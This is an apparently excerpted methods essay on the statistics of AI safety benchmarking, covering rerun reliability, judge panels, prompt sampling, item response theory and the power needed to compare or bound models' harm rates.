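A correlation across a whole profile can also be high when one of the measures is unreliable, so the evaluator should calculate a separate ICC across the panel for each measure. If reliability is 0.9 for deception and 0.2 for flattery, the evaluator can trust a model's position in the panel on deception much more than its position on flattery.

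A third check is whether a rerun can be matched to its model. The evaluator correlates one model's centred profile from the first run with every model's centred profile from the second, and records whether the correlation is highest with the model's own profile. In a panel of 20 models, guessing would succeed 5% of the time. Matching tests the profile as a whole, but it is easier when the panel contains very different models, which also raises the ICC.

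### Difference scores

Many safety questions concern a difference, such as how much a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's safety training) raises the compliance rate. If the scores with and without the jailbreak have the same variance and the same reliability R, and correlate at r across models, then

reliability of the difference = (R − r) / (1 − r)

The formula assumes that the errors in the two scores are independent. If R is 0.9, the difference between the scores has a reliability of 0.8 when they correlate at 0.5, but only 0.5 when they correlate at 0.8. At a correlation of 0.9, the reliability would be 0, meaning the difference would be entirely noise.

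Using one of the original scores instead of the difference between them rarely solves the problem. *Reliability of individual differences in distractor suppression driven by statistical learning* explains why psychologists keep using differences despite their low reliability. A person's response time in one condition may be short because that person is fast at everything. Similarly, a model that complies with 40% of jailbroken requests may have complied with 38% of them without the jailbreak.

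More answers in both conditions make the difference more reliable. In the case with a reliability of 0.5, doubling the runs would raise it to 0.67. The evaluator should still calculate the reliability of the difference itself, because it can be much lower than 0.9 even when each original score has a reliability of 0.9.

### Scores near 0% or 100%

As models become safer, their scores cluster near 0%. The noise decreases, but the differences between models usually decrease faster. If a model has the same chance p of giving an unsafe answer to each of 200 prompts, the noise variance of its score is p(1 − p)/200, which is largest when p is 50% and zero when p is 0% or 100%.

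| Panel's average rate | Standard deviation of true rates | Typical noise in one run | Reliability of one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 points | 3.5 points | 0.67 |
| 2% | 0.5 points | 1.0 point | 0.20 |

The ranking in the second panel is far less reliable even though each score is more precise, which is another reason to report the standard error alongside the ICC. Stanford AIMS Lab adds that a benchmark can be highly reliable over a wide range of models and still fail to separate the best ones if those have all reached the limit of the scale.

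In the mental-health study, the judges' consistency with the experts was between 0.85 and 0.95 for the quality of guidance but only between 0.26 and 0.69 for safety. A ceiling effect may explain some of the poor results for safety, since the experts' average safety ratings of the nine models all fell between 4.46 and 4.96 out of 5, and their variance was about a sixth of that for guidance. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* suggests a different explanation, that judging safety may require expertise the judges lack.

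If the judges had been equally noisy on safety and guidance, this smaller spread would have lowered the ICC from 0.88 to about 0.54 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 0.85 to about 0.47 for GPT-4o. Their actual values were 0.69 and 0.48, so neither seems to have judged safety less precisely than guidance. The same calculation gives about 0.74 for o4-mini, far above its actual 0.26, so o4-mini does seem to have judged safety less precisely. These comparisons are rough because they rest on only nine models. The 95% interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's safety ICC runs from 0.33 to 0.96.

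If every model scores 0% in every run, the ICC is 0/0, which is undefined. Krzemińska and colleagues avoided such cases by excluding measures on which at least 99% of results fell into one category. An evaluator can still report an upper limit on each model's rate of unsafe answers. If a model gives no unsafe answers among 400 (200 prompts, two runs), its true rate on those prompts is unlikely to be above about 0.75%, because a higher rate would produce at least one unsafe answer more than 95% of the time.

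Floors also limit difference scores. A model that starts at 2% can improve by at most 2 points, however effective the new training is. Zhang and colleagues give a similar warning about GPT-4.1, which seemed little affected by irrelevant text on HLE but answered only 3.8% of the questions correctly without that text.

Converting rates to log-odds (the logarithm of the rate divided by one minus the rate) makes proportional changes easier to compare. A fall from 2% to 1% then counts about as much as a fall from 50% to 33%, because both roughly halve the odds. The conversion also magnifies noise near 0%, and it cannot add information missing from the answers. To tell very safe models apart, the evaluator needs harder prompts or many more answers.

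## Choosing how many prompts, runs and judges

An evaluator can work out how many runs a panel needs by solving the Spearman-Brown formula for n. If a single run has a reliability of ICC and the evaluator wants the average of n runs to reach a target,

n = target × (1 − ICC) / (ICC × (1 − target))

rounded up to a whole number. For a target of 0.8, this is four times the ratio of rerun noise to between-model variance. For 0.9, it is nine times that ratio.

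| Measurement from an earlier example | ICC | Repeats for 0.8 | Repeats for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual effects among the twelve models | 1/17 | 64 | 144 |
| Compliance in the panel averaging 2% | 0.20 | 16 | 36 |
| Average brain-imaging measure | 0.397 | 7 | 14 |
| Stroop effect, first group of students | 0.60 | 3 | 6 |
| Unsafe answers of the five models | 0.87 | 1 | 2 |

The number of runs needed is uncertain because the ICC is uncertain. The ICC's 95% interval for the five models ran from 0.20 to 0.99, so reaching a reliability of 0.8 could take from one to 16 runs.

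Wiedmann and colleagues solved the same equation for AI agents on scientific tasks, treating agent configurations as the objects of measurement. Based on completed runs on three of the tasks, an average of 6.2 runs per configuration would give a reliability of 0.8. Counting only runs that made a genuine attempt at the task lowers this to 4.7, so they advise using about five. The number for single tasks ranged from 4.1 to 54. The highest came from a multiple-choice astronomy test on which almost every run relied on the same weak specialist model, so the configurations hardly differed.

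Five runs may be too few in practice, because many runs ended without a score. In 42% of configurations, the agent finished in some runs but not in others. On the three tasks behind the average, about 76% of runs finished and about 79% of those made a genuine attempt. At these rates, an evaluator would have to start about eight runs to get 4.7 usable ones.

The formula covers rerun noise only. However many runs the evaluator adds, the resulting reliability applies to the same prompts and the same judge.

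### Prompts as a separate source of error

Suppose that 190 of 200 prompts never lead a model to give an unsafe answer, and the other 10 do so half the time. The model's true rate of unsafe answers on these prompts is 2.5%. Only the 10 unstable prompts can change the score on a rerun. Each adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the variance of the number of unsafe answers, so the variance is 2.5 and the standard deviation is 1.58 answers, or 0.79 percentage points.

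Another evaluator might draw 200 new prompts from the same source, where 5% of prompts are unstable. That set could contain 6 unstable prompts, or 15. When the random choice of prompts is included, each answer has a 2.5% chance of being unsafe, so the score has a variance of 0.025 × 0.975 / 200 and a standard deviation of 1.10 percentage points.

| Design | Answers | Standard deviation, same prompts | Standard deviation, new prompts |
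|---|---|---|---|
| 200 prompts, one run | 200 | 0.79 | 1.10 |
| 200 prompts, ten runs | 2,000 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 2,000 prompts, one run | 2,000 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

Running each prompt ten times removes more than two thirds of the error on the same prompts but only about a quarter of the error on new ones. Even with unlimited runs, the error on new prompts would still be 0.77 points. Collecting the 2,000 answers from 2,000 different prompts instead reduces it to 0.35 points.

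*Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the general rule. With T answers in total and M answers per prompt, the variance of an average is

(M × variance between prompts + variance within prompts) / T

which is smallest when M is 1. The derivation assumes that new prompts are independent and cost nothing. Good safety prompts take work to write, and ten rewordings of one request are not ten independent prompts.

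As with the GAIA questions, the error from drawing new prompts matters only if a claim extends beyond the prompts the evaluator used. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, lists several benchmarks whose published intervals account only for variation between reruns, and advises readers to treat such intervals as lower bounds on uncertainty. OpenAI acknowledges in its GPT-5 system card that resampling attempts at the same problems "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals".

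Giving every model the same prompts removes part of the error from a comparison. If the draw includes many difficult prompts, all the models' scores shift together, so the differences between them change less. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends such paired comparisons for this reason. The error that remains comes from models failing on different prompts.

### Generalizability theory

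Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and three co-authors set out in a 1972 book, extends the reliability calculation to several sources of error at once. In the first step, which psychologists call a G-study, the evaluator runs a pilot in which every model answers every prompt and every judge scores every answer, then uses the scores to estimate a variance component for each source. In the second step, the D-study, the evaluator puts these components into a formula to project the reliability of larger or smaller designs before running them.

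For n_p prompts, n_j judges and n_r runs, the error variance when ranking models is

s_mp/n_p + s_mj/n_j + s_mpj/(n_p × n_j) + s_e/(n_p × n_j × n_r)

| Component | What it measures | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| s_mp | How much the models differ in which prompts they fail on | 60 |
| s_mj | How much the judges differ in which models they score more harshly | 1 |
| s_mpj | How much the judges disagree about particular models on particular prompts | 20 |
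| s_e | Noise that changes when a model answers the same prompt again and the same judge scores it | 40 |

The generalizability coefficient, which is the reliability of the chosen design, equals the between-model variance divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance. We can combine the invented values above, which are in squared percentage points, with a between-model variance of 4. The last column below gives the minimum detectable difference between two models, which is 1.96 × √(2 × error variance).

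| Prompts | Judges | Runs | Verdicts per model | Reliability | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 1 | 50 | 0.54 | 5.1 points |
| 50 | 1 | 10 | 500 | 0.60 | 4.5 points |
| 500 | 1 | 1 | 500 | 0.76 | 3.1 points |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1 | Unlimited | 0.80 | 2.8 points |
| 200 | 3 | 1 | 600 | 0.85 | 2.4 points |

Running 50 prompts ten times helps little because it reduces only the last of the four terms, whereas using 500 prompts reduces three. The term s_mj/n_j does not depend on the number of prompts, so with one judge the reliability can never exceed 4/(4 + 1), or 0.80. Two judges and 250 prompts would require the same 500 verdicts as one judge and 500 prompts, but would raise the reliability from 0.76 to 0.82.

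The formula applies when each judge scores a freshly sampled answer. Evaluators usually save money by having all the judges score the same answer, but extra judges then do not average out the randomness in that answer. If s_e consists entirely of this randomness, three judges scoring the same answer to each of 200 prompts give a reliability of 0.82 instead of 0.85, but the tested model only has to produce 200 answers instead of 600.

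The formula leaves out shifts that affect all models equally, such as when a judge is strict or a set of prompts is difficult. To claim that a model's score is above or below a limit, the evaluator has to add three terms: the variance between prompts divided by n_p, the variance in judges' strictness divided by n_j, and the variance from the interaction between prompts and judges divided by n_p × n_j.

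The ceiling also disappears if the evaluator limits claims to one particular judge's scores. The component s_mj then counts as a real difference between models, and one judge with 500 prompts has a reliability of 5/5.24, or 0.95. In Kishore's tutorial, treating the judges as fixed raises the coefficient from 0.93 to 0.98.

The pilot needs at least two runs. Stanford AIMS Lab explains that an evaluator with only one graded answer from each model to each prompt cannot tell whether a model is unusually weak on that prompt or answered badly by chance. The difference affects the design because reruns average out only the effect of chance.

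### How high the single-judge ceiling is

Anand measured the ceiling with 350,000 judgments. Most of the analysis covers 42 AI systems (14 models with three prompt configurations each). Nine judges scored the systems' answers from 0 to 5, three times per answer. The prompts came from MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, which measure general answer quality rather than safety, and from a set that Anand wrote and screened.

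| Prompts | Ceiling, all nine judges | Ceiling, six current judges | Judges needed for 0.8 (nine / six) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 / 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 / 3 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 / 1 |
| Screened set | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2 / 1 |

The last column assumes 30 prompts and three repeated verdicts. The six-judge panel leaves out a deliberately weak model, an older model, and a duplicate of another judge that runs on a different provider's servers. Anand treats the six as the main panel because nobody would choose the other three for real work. With this panel, one judge can reach 0.8 on three of the four sets. On MT-Bench, the ceiling is only 0.002 below 0.8, with a 95% interval from 0.68 to 0.87, so it is unclear whether one judge could reach 0.8 there.

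A ceiling slightly above the target is of little practical use, because the number of prompts needed grows very quickly as the target approaches the ceiling. In one of Anand's analyses with a ceiling of 0.798, a single judge needed 77 prompts to reach 0.75 and 209 to reach 0.78. With 30 prompts, two judges reached 0.75 and three reached 0.78.

That analysis used MT-Bench's own instructions, with a 1–10 scale and reference answers for some questions, instead of a general 0–5 rubric. With the same systems, prompts and eight judges, this change raised the ceiling from 0.623 to 0.798 and cut the number of judges needed for 0.8 from 18 to three. An evaluator should therefore try to improve the judge's instructions before adding more judges.

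Asking judges to choose the better of two answers had an even larger effect. In a smaller experiment, four judges compared each system's answers with those of one fixed model. The ceiling was 0.986 (interval 0.934 to 1.000), but this estimate comes from only 11 systems. The judges also showed an order bias. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second, and for one system the difference was 25 points. Running every comparison in both orders balances the bias but doubles the number of calls.

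Even with both orders, the minimum detectable difference was 19.1 percentage points with 30 prompts and one judge, and still about 10 points with 500 prompts. The median improvement in the published win rates that Anand collected was 7 points. Pairwise scoring also shows only which model is safer, so a developer who must keep unsafe answers below 2% still needs each answer scored on its own.

These ceilings do not carry over directly to safety evaluations. Many safety judges answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a reply complied with a request, and they may agree more than judges who rate quality from 0 to 5. Anand also repeated only the judging of stored answers, so any randomness in the systems' answers went into s_mp, and the results cannot show how much rerunning the systems would help. Each system was a combination of a model and a prompt configuration. When Anand made the models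 the objects of measurement instead, MT-Bench's ceiling with nine judges fell from 0.600 to 0.404.

Extra judges help most when they are independent. The variance between the duplicate judge and its original was only 1.4% to 5% of the variance between different current models. In a separate panel of open-weight judges, those from different model families disagreed 2.17 times as much as those from the same family. Three judges from three developers should therefore represent the range of possible judges better than three from one developer.

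### Judges and safety scores

Messing ran a pilot on AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the non-profit MLCommons, which paid his salary for the work. Three judges scored 141 answers that four models gave to 36 prompts. About 94% of the answers were safe, and most of the disagreement was about the rest.

Overall differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the benchmark's average score. Their disagreements about particular answers accounted for another 16.7%, and differences in how the wording of the instructions affected each judge accounted for 12.4%. Wording on its own and variation between repeated verdicts by the same judge each accounted for less than 0.5%.

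According to the projection, using three judges and three wordings of the instructions would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the original cost. The largest design, with five wordings, three judges and eight repeats, would cut it by only another 5% at 120 times the original cost. Scoring fewer answers with more judges would reduce the error by 9% at the original cost.

Messing's percentages are not comparable with Anand's ceilings. Messing studied the level of an average score, where a judge's strictness counts as error, and his statistical model does not separate out the interaction between tested model and judge that creates the ceiling. Both studies nevertheless support using several judges, which makes the level of a score depend less on one judge's strictness and a ranking depend less on one judge's preferences among models.

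More data can even make a single judge's results more misleading. Messing tested this on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. With 2,000 comparisons, the usual 95% interval from one judge and one wording contained the average result of three judges and five wordings only 78% of the time. The extra comparisons had narrowed the interval without moving it closer to that average.

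Kishore illustrates the same problem with simulated ratings of 120 short texts, so the numbers are not evidence about real judges. Repeated ratings from one judge with one wording agreed closely, at 0.91 to 0.94. When other judges and wordings were treated as equally acceptable, the reliability of a single rating was 0.74. Five repeats raised it to 0.78, whereas four ratings from two judges with two wordings each raised it to 0.88. Three judges with four wordings each reached 0.93 with 12 ratings per text, and repeating all 12 five times added only 0.01.

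The simulated judges also gave longer texts higher scores than human raters did. Neither the reliability coefficients nor the overall agreement with human raters revealed this built-in bias. It appeared only when Kishore checked whether the gap between the judges' and humans' scores grew with text length.

### Dividing a fixed budget

If every verdict costs the same and each prompt is run once, the error formula has a simple optimum. With B verdicts per model, n_p × n_j equals B, so the last two terms of the formula are fixed. The first two are smallest when

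number of judges = √(B × s_mj / s_mp)

For 600 verdicts and the illustrative components, this gives √10, or about three judges, and therefore about 200 prompts. The best number of judges and the best number of prompts both grow with the square root of the budget.

Anand's calculations for MT-Bench fit this rule. The best division was 30 prompts and four judges for 120 verdicts, 60 prompts and six judges for 360, and 108 prompts and ten judges for 1,080. Applying the square-root formula to the published components gives 3.5, 6.1 and 10.5 judges. One verdict per judge on each prompt was best at every budget, because repeating a verdict reduces only the last term, while adding a prompt reduces that term and others.

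Repeats become worthwhile when the evaluator runs out of prompts. Messing simulated different budgets for MMLU, a multiple-choice test, using 200 questions. One design added questions first and then, when there were none left, added new wordings of the instructions. Asking each question three times produced an error 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as that design's. Asking each question once worked as well as that design until the questions ran out, after which its error stopped falling.

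A few repeats can also show how precise a score is. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, give the example of 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each. If a model always gets the same result on a task, one run per task is enough to find its exact score. But after one run per task, the evaluator can't know that the other four would agree, so a valid confidence interval has to stay wide. They solve this by running all 880 tasks once and a random 220 a second time. If few of the 220 pairs disagree, the evaluator can narrow the interval.

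On a coding benchmark, this gave narrower intervals than picking 1,100 of the planned runs at random in 15 of 16 cases, with a median reduction in width of 30.6%. The equivalent for 200 safety prompts would be 250 answers, with 50 prompts run twice. These intervals apply only to the fixed set of prompts.

An evaluator could also give more repeats to the prompts whose scores vary most. Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, found that collecting more verdicts on the answers whose scores varied most reduced the largest errors, compared with collecting the same number for every answer. Their method updates its variance estimates as verdicts come in. Estimating the variance from a small fixed pilot is riskier. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work in which noise in the pilot made the allocation less efficient than an even split. For example,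 a prompt that produces unsafe answers 10% of the time has a 73% chance of producing none in three attempts, and would then look stable and receive no further runs.

### Choosing better prompts instead of more

All these calculations treat prompts as interchangeable, but a prompt that every model refuses does nothing to rank them. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, assigns each prompt a difficulty and a discrimination, which is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. The probability of a safe answer from a model with safety level θ is

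P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where a is the prompt's discrimination and b its difficulty. The information that the prompt provides about the model is a² × P × (1 − P), which is highest when the model is equally likely to pass or fail. If two prompts discriminate equally well, one that the model passes half the time is as informative as about 13 that it passes 98% of the time.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied the method to eight safety benchmarks and up to 192 models in a study involving the UK AI Security Institute. They estimated the properties of the prompts from three quarters of the models and tested shortened benchmarks on the rest. In adaptive testing, a program picks each new prompt based on the model's earlier answers. With about ten prompts chosen this way, they estimated the full scores on three of the benchmarks with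 18% to 34% less error than with ten random prompts. The resulting model rankings correlated at 0.92 to 0.94 with those from the full benchmarks.

The researchers put the saving at 97% to 99% of the cost, but adaptive selection explains only part of it. If the error of a random sample falls with the square root of its size, about 15 to 23 random prompts would be as accurate as ten chosen adaptively, so most of the saving comes from accepting a rougher estimate. With 50 prompts, random selection matched or beat adaptive selection on five of the eight benchmarks.

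The method also needs many models. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted a standard version to half of their models, the 25 prompts that seemed most discriminating on one benchmark kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination in the other half. Adding statistical assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards typical values raised this to 68%. The researchers collected only one answer per prompt, at temperature 0, so their results do not show whether a ten-prompt score would be similar on a rerun at a higher temperature.

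Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, tested adaptive prompt selection on six benchmarks, with mixed results. On AIR-Bench 2024, six adaptively selected prompts out of 5,694 gave a ranking that correlated at 0.91 with the full benchmark's. On HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, random prompts did as well as selected ones. On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test, about 556 random questions reached a correlation of 0.90, while adaptive selection had not reached it with 3,000. They recommend the method for expensive evaluations that many models will take, and the full benchmark for small or one-off evaluations.

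Anand used a simpler screen. He had five systems answer 71 candidate prompts and kept the 38 on which their scores differed most. The variance between systems was 0.456 on the 30 prompts used in the main study, compared with 0.044 on MT-Bench. s_mp was also higher, at 0.474 compared with 0.286, because prompts that separate systems do not all rank them in the same order.

The prompts were chosen because they showed differences between systems, so finding such differences again would be circular if the choice reflected only the screening judge's biases or quirks of the five systems used for screening. The screening judge was not one of the nine judges, and the prompts' discrimination correlated at 0.757 between random halves of the main panel, so the differences were largely repeatable. But among ten leading models, differences between models accounted for only 1.9% of the variance in scores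 on the screened prompts.

Screening out the prompts that every model refuses raises the compliance rate even though the models haven't changed, so the rate no longer estimates compliance with harmful requests in general. A very short test is also unsuitable for finding rare harms, which takes many answers. A selected set is therefore best used for ranking models, alongside a random set for estimating rates.

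One short test cannot cover every kind of safety. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found three partly separate dimensions of safety, which they call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so combining the two scores would partly cancel the differences between models. The evaluator should therefore choose the number of prompts, runs and judges separately for each measure in a profile.

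### A sizing procedure and its cost

The following steps apply to a panel of 12 models, with the illustrative components as the result of the pilot.

1. Define the claim. The evaluator decides whether the score will serve to rank models or to check a limit, whether the claim extends to new prompts and other judges, and what reliability or minimum detectable difference it requires. This costs no model calls.

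2. Run a pilot. Ten models, 40 prompts, two runs and three judges from different developers require 800 answers and 2,400 verdicts. In the study by Wiedmann and colleagues, the average cost of an agent's attempt at a task ranged from $0.11 to $0.42, depending on the task. At those prices, 800 attempts would cost roughly $90 to $340 before judging. Short answers to single prompts would cost much less.

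3. Estimate the variance components and their uncertainty. This takes little computing time, but the between-model variance will be imprecise. Even if the ten models' true scores were known exactly, an estimate of 4 would have a 95% interval from about 1.9 to 13. The minimum detectable difference does not depend on this variance, which is why Anand prefers it for planning. The judge components are uncertain too when they come from only three judges.

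4. Project several designs, including pessimistic ones. With 200 prompts, three judges and a fresh answer for each judge, the projected reliability is 0.85. If s_mj were 2 instead of 1, it would be 0.79, and two more judges would raise it to 0.84. The projection is free, and the extra judges would cost 400 more verdicts per model.

5. Run the full evaluation. Twelve models and 200 prompts require 2,400 answers and 7,200 verdicts if the three judges share each answer. Fresh answers for each judge would triple the number of answers. Rerunning a random 50 prompts for every model adds 600 answers and 1,800 verdicts, and shows whether the noise is as low as the pilot suggested.

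6. Have people read a sample of the answers and compare their verdicts with the judges', checking whether the disagreements depend on features such as length. At two minutes per answer, 200 answers take one person almost seven hours.

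## Comparing groups of models with few prompts or few models

The sizing procedure above is for ranking models or checking a model against a limit. An evaluator may instead want to know how much a kind of safety training lowers compliance on average across a group of models, whether one model is safer than another, or whether safety scores correlate with some other property, such as model size. A design large enough for one of these purposes can be far too small for another.

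Statistical power is the probability that a study will produce a statistically significant result if a real effect of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. The minimum detectable differences in the previous section were 1.96 standard errors. If the true difference is exactly that size, power is only about 50%, because the measured difference is equally likely to fall above or below the threshold. For 80% power, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84). With 200 prompts and three judges, this raises the minimum detectable difference from 2.4 points to 3.4.

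### The average of a group of models

If an evaluator measures N models n times each, the variance of the group average is

(between-model variance + noise/n) / N

In the twelve-model example, extra safety training lowered compliance by an average of 5 points. The true effects had a variance of 1, and the noise had a variance of 16.

| Repetitions per model | Standard error, models in general | Standard error, these twelve only | Smallest average effect with 80% power, models in general |
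|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.19 | 1.15 | 3.7 points |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 2.0 points |
| 64 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 1.0 point |
| Unlimited | 0.29 | 0 | 0.9 points |

The last column uses 3.08 standard errors instead of 2.8 because the evaluator must estimate the spread of the effects from only twelve models. One repetition was enough to detect the 5-point effect, but detecting a 1-point effect would take 64. After that, further repetitions hardly help, and only more models can make the average more precise.

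The third column applies if the conclusion concerns only the models tested. For example, a developer may want to know whether the training helped the twelve models it sells. The differences between their true effects are then part of the answer, not a source of error, so the variance is noise/(n × N). The evaluator needs at least two repetitions to estimate the noise separately from those differences. NIST, the US standards agency, similarly distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on one fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on the larger population of similar questions.

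The best use of extra effort depends on whether the variance of the true effects or the variance of the noise is larger. Here, testing 48 models once would give a standard error of 0.60, only slightly better than testing twelve models four times. If the true effects had a variance of 16 and the noise a variance of 1, testing twelve models four times instead of once would reduce the standard error only from 1.19 to 1.16, while testing 48 models once would still reduce it to 0.60.

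### Group results can also fail to replicate

Brain-imaging tasks usually produce clearer group averages than individual differences, but group results are not always dependable. In *Small sample sizes reduce the replicability of task-based fMRI studies*, Turner, Paul and colleagues (2018) used data from eleven tasks, repeatedly drawing two separate groups of equal size and comparing their average maps of brain activity. Each group needed 36 people before one map explained, on average, more than half of the variance in the other.

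Agreement about which points were significant was worse. With 36 people per group, fewer than half of the peaks (the most active point in each cluster) in one map were also significant in the other. With 121 people per group, more than 20% of the peaks in one map were still not significant in the other. Conditions were favourable, since both groups came from the same population and were scanned with the same scanner and procedures. Results also depended on the task. According to *Influence of sample size and analytic approach on stability and interpretation*, the correlation between maps from two groups of 121 ranged from below 0.6 for a gambling task to above 0.9 for a language task.

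Turner and colleagues warn against using a high intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) to justify a small sample, because larger differences between people raise the ICC but make the group average less precise.

Nee (2019) objected in *fMRI replicability depends upon sufficient individual-level data* that the scans, at around ten minutes per task, had been too short. Nee reanalysed data from 46 people who had each spent an hour or more on one task. With 23 people per group and two ten-minute runs per person, about 65% of peaks replicated. The earlier study had needed 64 people per group to reach that rate. The benefit of extra runs began to diminish after about four, as the formula predicts once noise/n is small compared with the variance between people.

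The amount of data did not fully explain replication. With six runs, nearly all the peaks replicated for one of Nee's contrasts but only half for another with the same scan time. Turner, Santander and colleagues (2019), in their *Reply to* Nee, applied the same analysis to a memory task, dividing a 22.5-minute scan into six parts. Replication was much poorer and improved only slightly as they added parts. They accept that both the number of people and the data per person matter, but think the number of people probably matters more.

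Sadil and Lindquist (2026), in *From maps to models*, took a more favourable view of small studies. They simulated studies by drawing samples from two datasets of 384 and 42,578 people. In the smaller dataset, 20 people were almost always enough to detect most of the ten most active regions in the emotion, language and movement tasks, while two other tasks needed 60 to 80. Much of the difference is due to the size of the effect. For 80% power, a simple test of an average needs 15 people if the effect is 0.8 standard deviations, 34 if it is 0.5 and 199 if it is 0.2.

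The same numbers apply to models. In the twelve-model example, the average effect was 5/√17, or 1.2 standard deviations of the measured effects, so twelve models were plenty. If a training method had an average effect of 0.2 standard deviations, evaluators would need either about 200 models to detect it, which few could find, or more repetitions to reduce the noise.

An evaluator who tests many safety measures at once has the same problem as a researcher with a brain map. Suppose a training method improves all 20 measures in an evaluation and each test has 50% power. If the results for different measures are independent, two studies would each find about ten significant improvements, but only about five would appear in both. Each team might conclude that the other's results had failed to replicate, even though all 20 improvements were real.

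### Detecting a difference between two models

The power to detect a difference between two models depends on the number of prompts. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculated the power of eight sets of safety prompts to detect a halving of the harm rate, from 1% to 0.5%. Reaching 80% power requires about 3,679 prompts per model with a one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement, and 4,670 with a two-sided test. HarmBench's 400 prompts give 18.7% power, and the largest of the eight sets, with 2,100 prompts, gives 59.3%.

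The power is so low because harmful answers are rare. With 400 prompts, we would expect four harmful answers from the first model and two from the second, and the safer model has about a 27% chance of giving at least as many as the other. With 3,679 prompts, the expected numbers are 37 and 18, and that outcome is very unlikely.

For a one-sided test with independent prompts, the number of prompts per model is approximately

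(1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two harm rates. Kaur's figure of 3,679 follows from this formula, and so do the others in the table.

| Change in harm rate | Prompts per model for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 20% to 10% | 155 |
| 8% to 4% | 433 |
| 1% to 0.5% | 3,679 |
| 0.1% to 0.05% | about 37,000 |

Existing benchmarks can therefore detect large improvements in common kinds of harm. Kaur assumed the harm rates rather than measuring them, so the power of a particular evaluation depends on how often its models actually fail.

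Published power calculations also need checking. In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) tested whether AI agents leak private information when they write messages for a user. They report that 117 scenarios can detect a difference of 11.7 percentage points between two leakage rates with 80% power. But that figure matches the formula for comparing one sample with a known rate. With two independent samples, both rates are uncertain, so the smallest detectable difference would be about 16 points, assuming the starting rate of roughly 65% that their figures imply. Their main conclusions still hold, because the leakage rates of the best and worst agents differ by more than 80 points.

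### Showing that one model's harm rate is low

A benchmark that is too small to compare two models may still be large enough to show that one model's harm rate is below a limit. If a model's true harm rate is p and the prompts are independent, the chance of no harmful answers to n prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit, with 95% confidence, of

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

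For HarmBench's 400 prompts, this gives the same limit of about 0.75% as the earlier example with 400 safe answers. The evaluator needs 299 prompts without a failure to show that the rate is below 1%, and 2,995 to show that it is below 0.1%. Kaur calculates that a model with a true rate of 0.1% still has a 59.4% chance of answering all 520 prompts of another benchmark, AdvBench, without a harmful answer.

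Kaur also calculates how much a perfect result should change a reader's opinion. Zero harmful answers to 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely at a true rate of 0.5% as at 1%, so the result is good evidence for the lower rate. The same result is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%. For very rare harms, even 100,000 prompts without a failure provide little evidence, and Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence instead of larger benchmarks.

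Using 299 prompts has a drawback for developers, because a model with a true rate of 0.5%, well within a limit of 1%, has only a 22% chance of giving no harmful answers. To give such a model an 80% chance of passing, the evaluator needs about 2,000 prompts and a rule that permits a few failures. That is still fewer than the 3,679 prompts per model needed to compare two models with rates of 1% and 0.5%.

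### Shared prompts and related prompts

In a paired comparison, the evaluator gives two models the same prompts, subtracts one model's result from the other's on each prompt, and calculates the standard error from these differences. The difference is zero on prompts where both models comply or both refuse.

Suppose model A complies with 48 of 400 harmful requests and model B with 32, a difference of 4 percentage points. If the evaluator ignores the pairing, the standard error is 2.1 points, and the 95% interval runs from just below 0 to 8.1 points. But if both models comply with the same 24 requests, A alone complies with another 24, and B alone with another 8, the paired standard error is 1.4 points and the interval is 1.3 to 6.7 points, so A is clearly less safe on requests of this kind.

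Pairing helps more when the models tend to fail on the same prompts. In the comparison of harm rates of 1% and 0.5%, the evaluator would need about 1,350 prompts instead of 3,679 in the best case, where the safer model fails only on prompts that the other model also fails. If the two models' failures are unrelated, pairing doesn't reduce the number of prompts needed. Rerun noise also limits the benefit, because two models with the same weaknesses can still fail on different prompts by chance.

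Benchmark authors often write several versions of one request. Results on these versions are correlated, like those of models from one family, so the earlier formula for the effective number of models also applies to prompts. With ten versions of each request and a correlation of 0.1 between results within a request, 400 prompts carry about as much information as 211 independent ones. The 117 scenarios of Goel and Gurevych are variants of 28 everyday requests, or about four per request. If results within a request correlate at 0.3, the 117 scenarios carry about as much information as 60 independent ones. In a paired comparison, the relevant correlation is the one between the differences for related prompts, and this correlation may be smaller.

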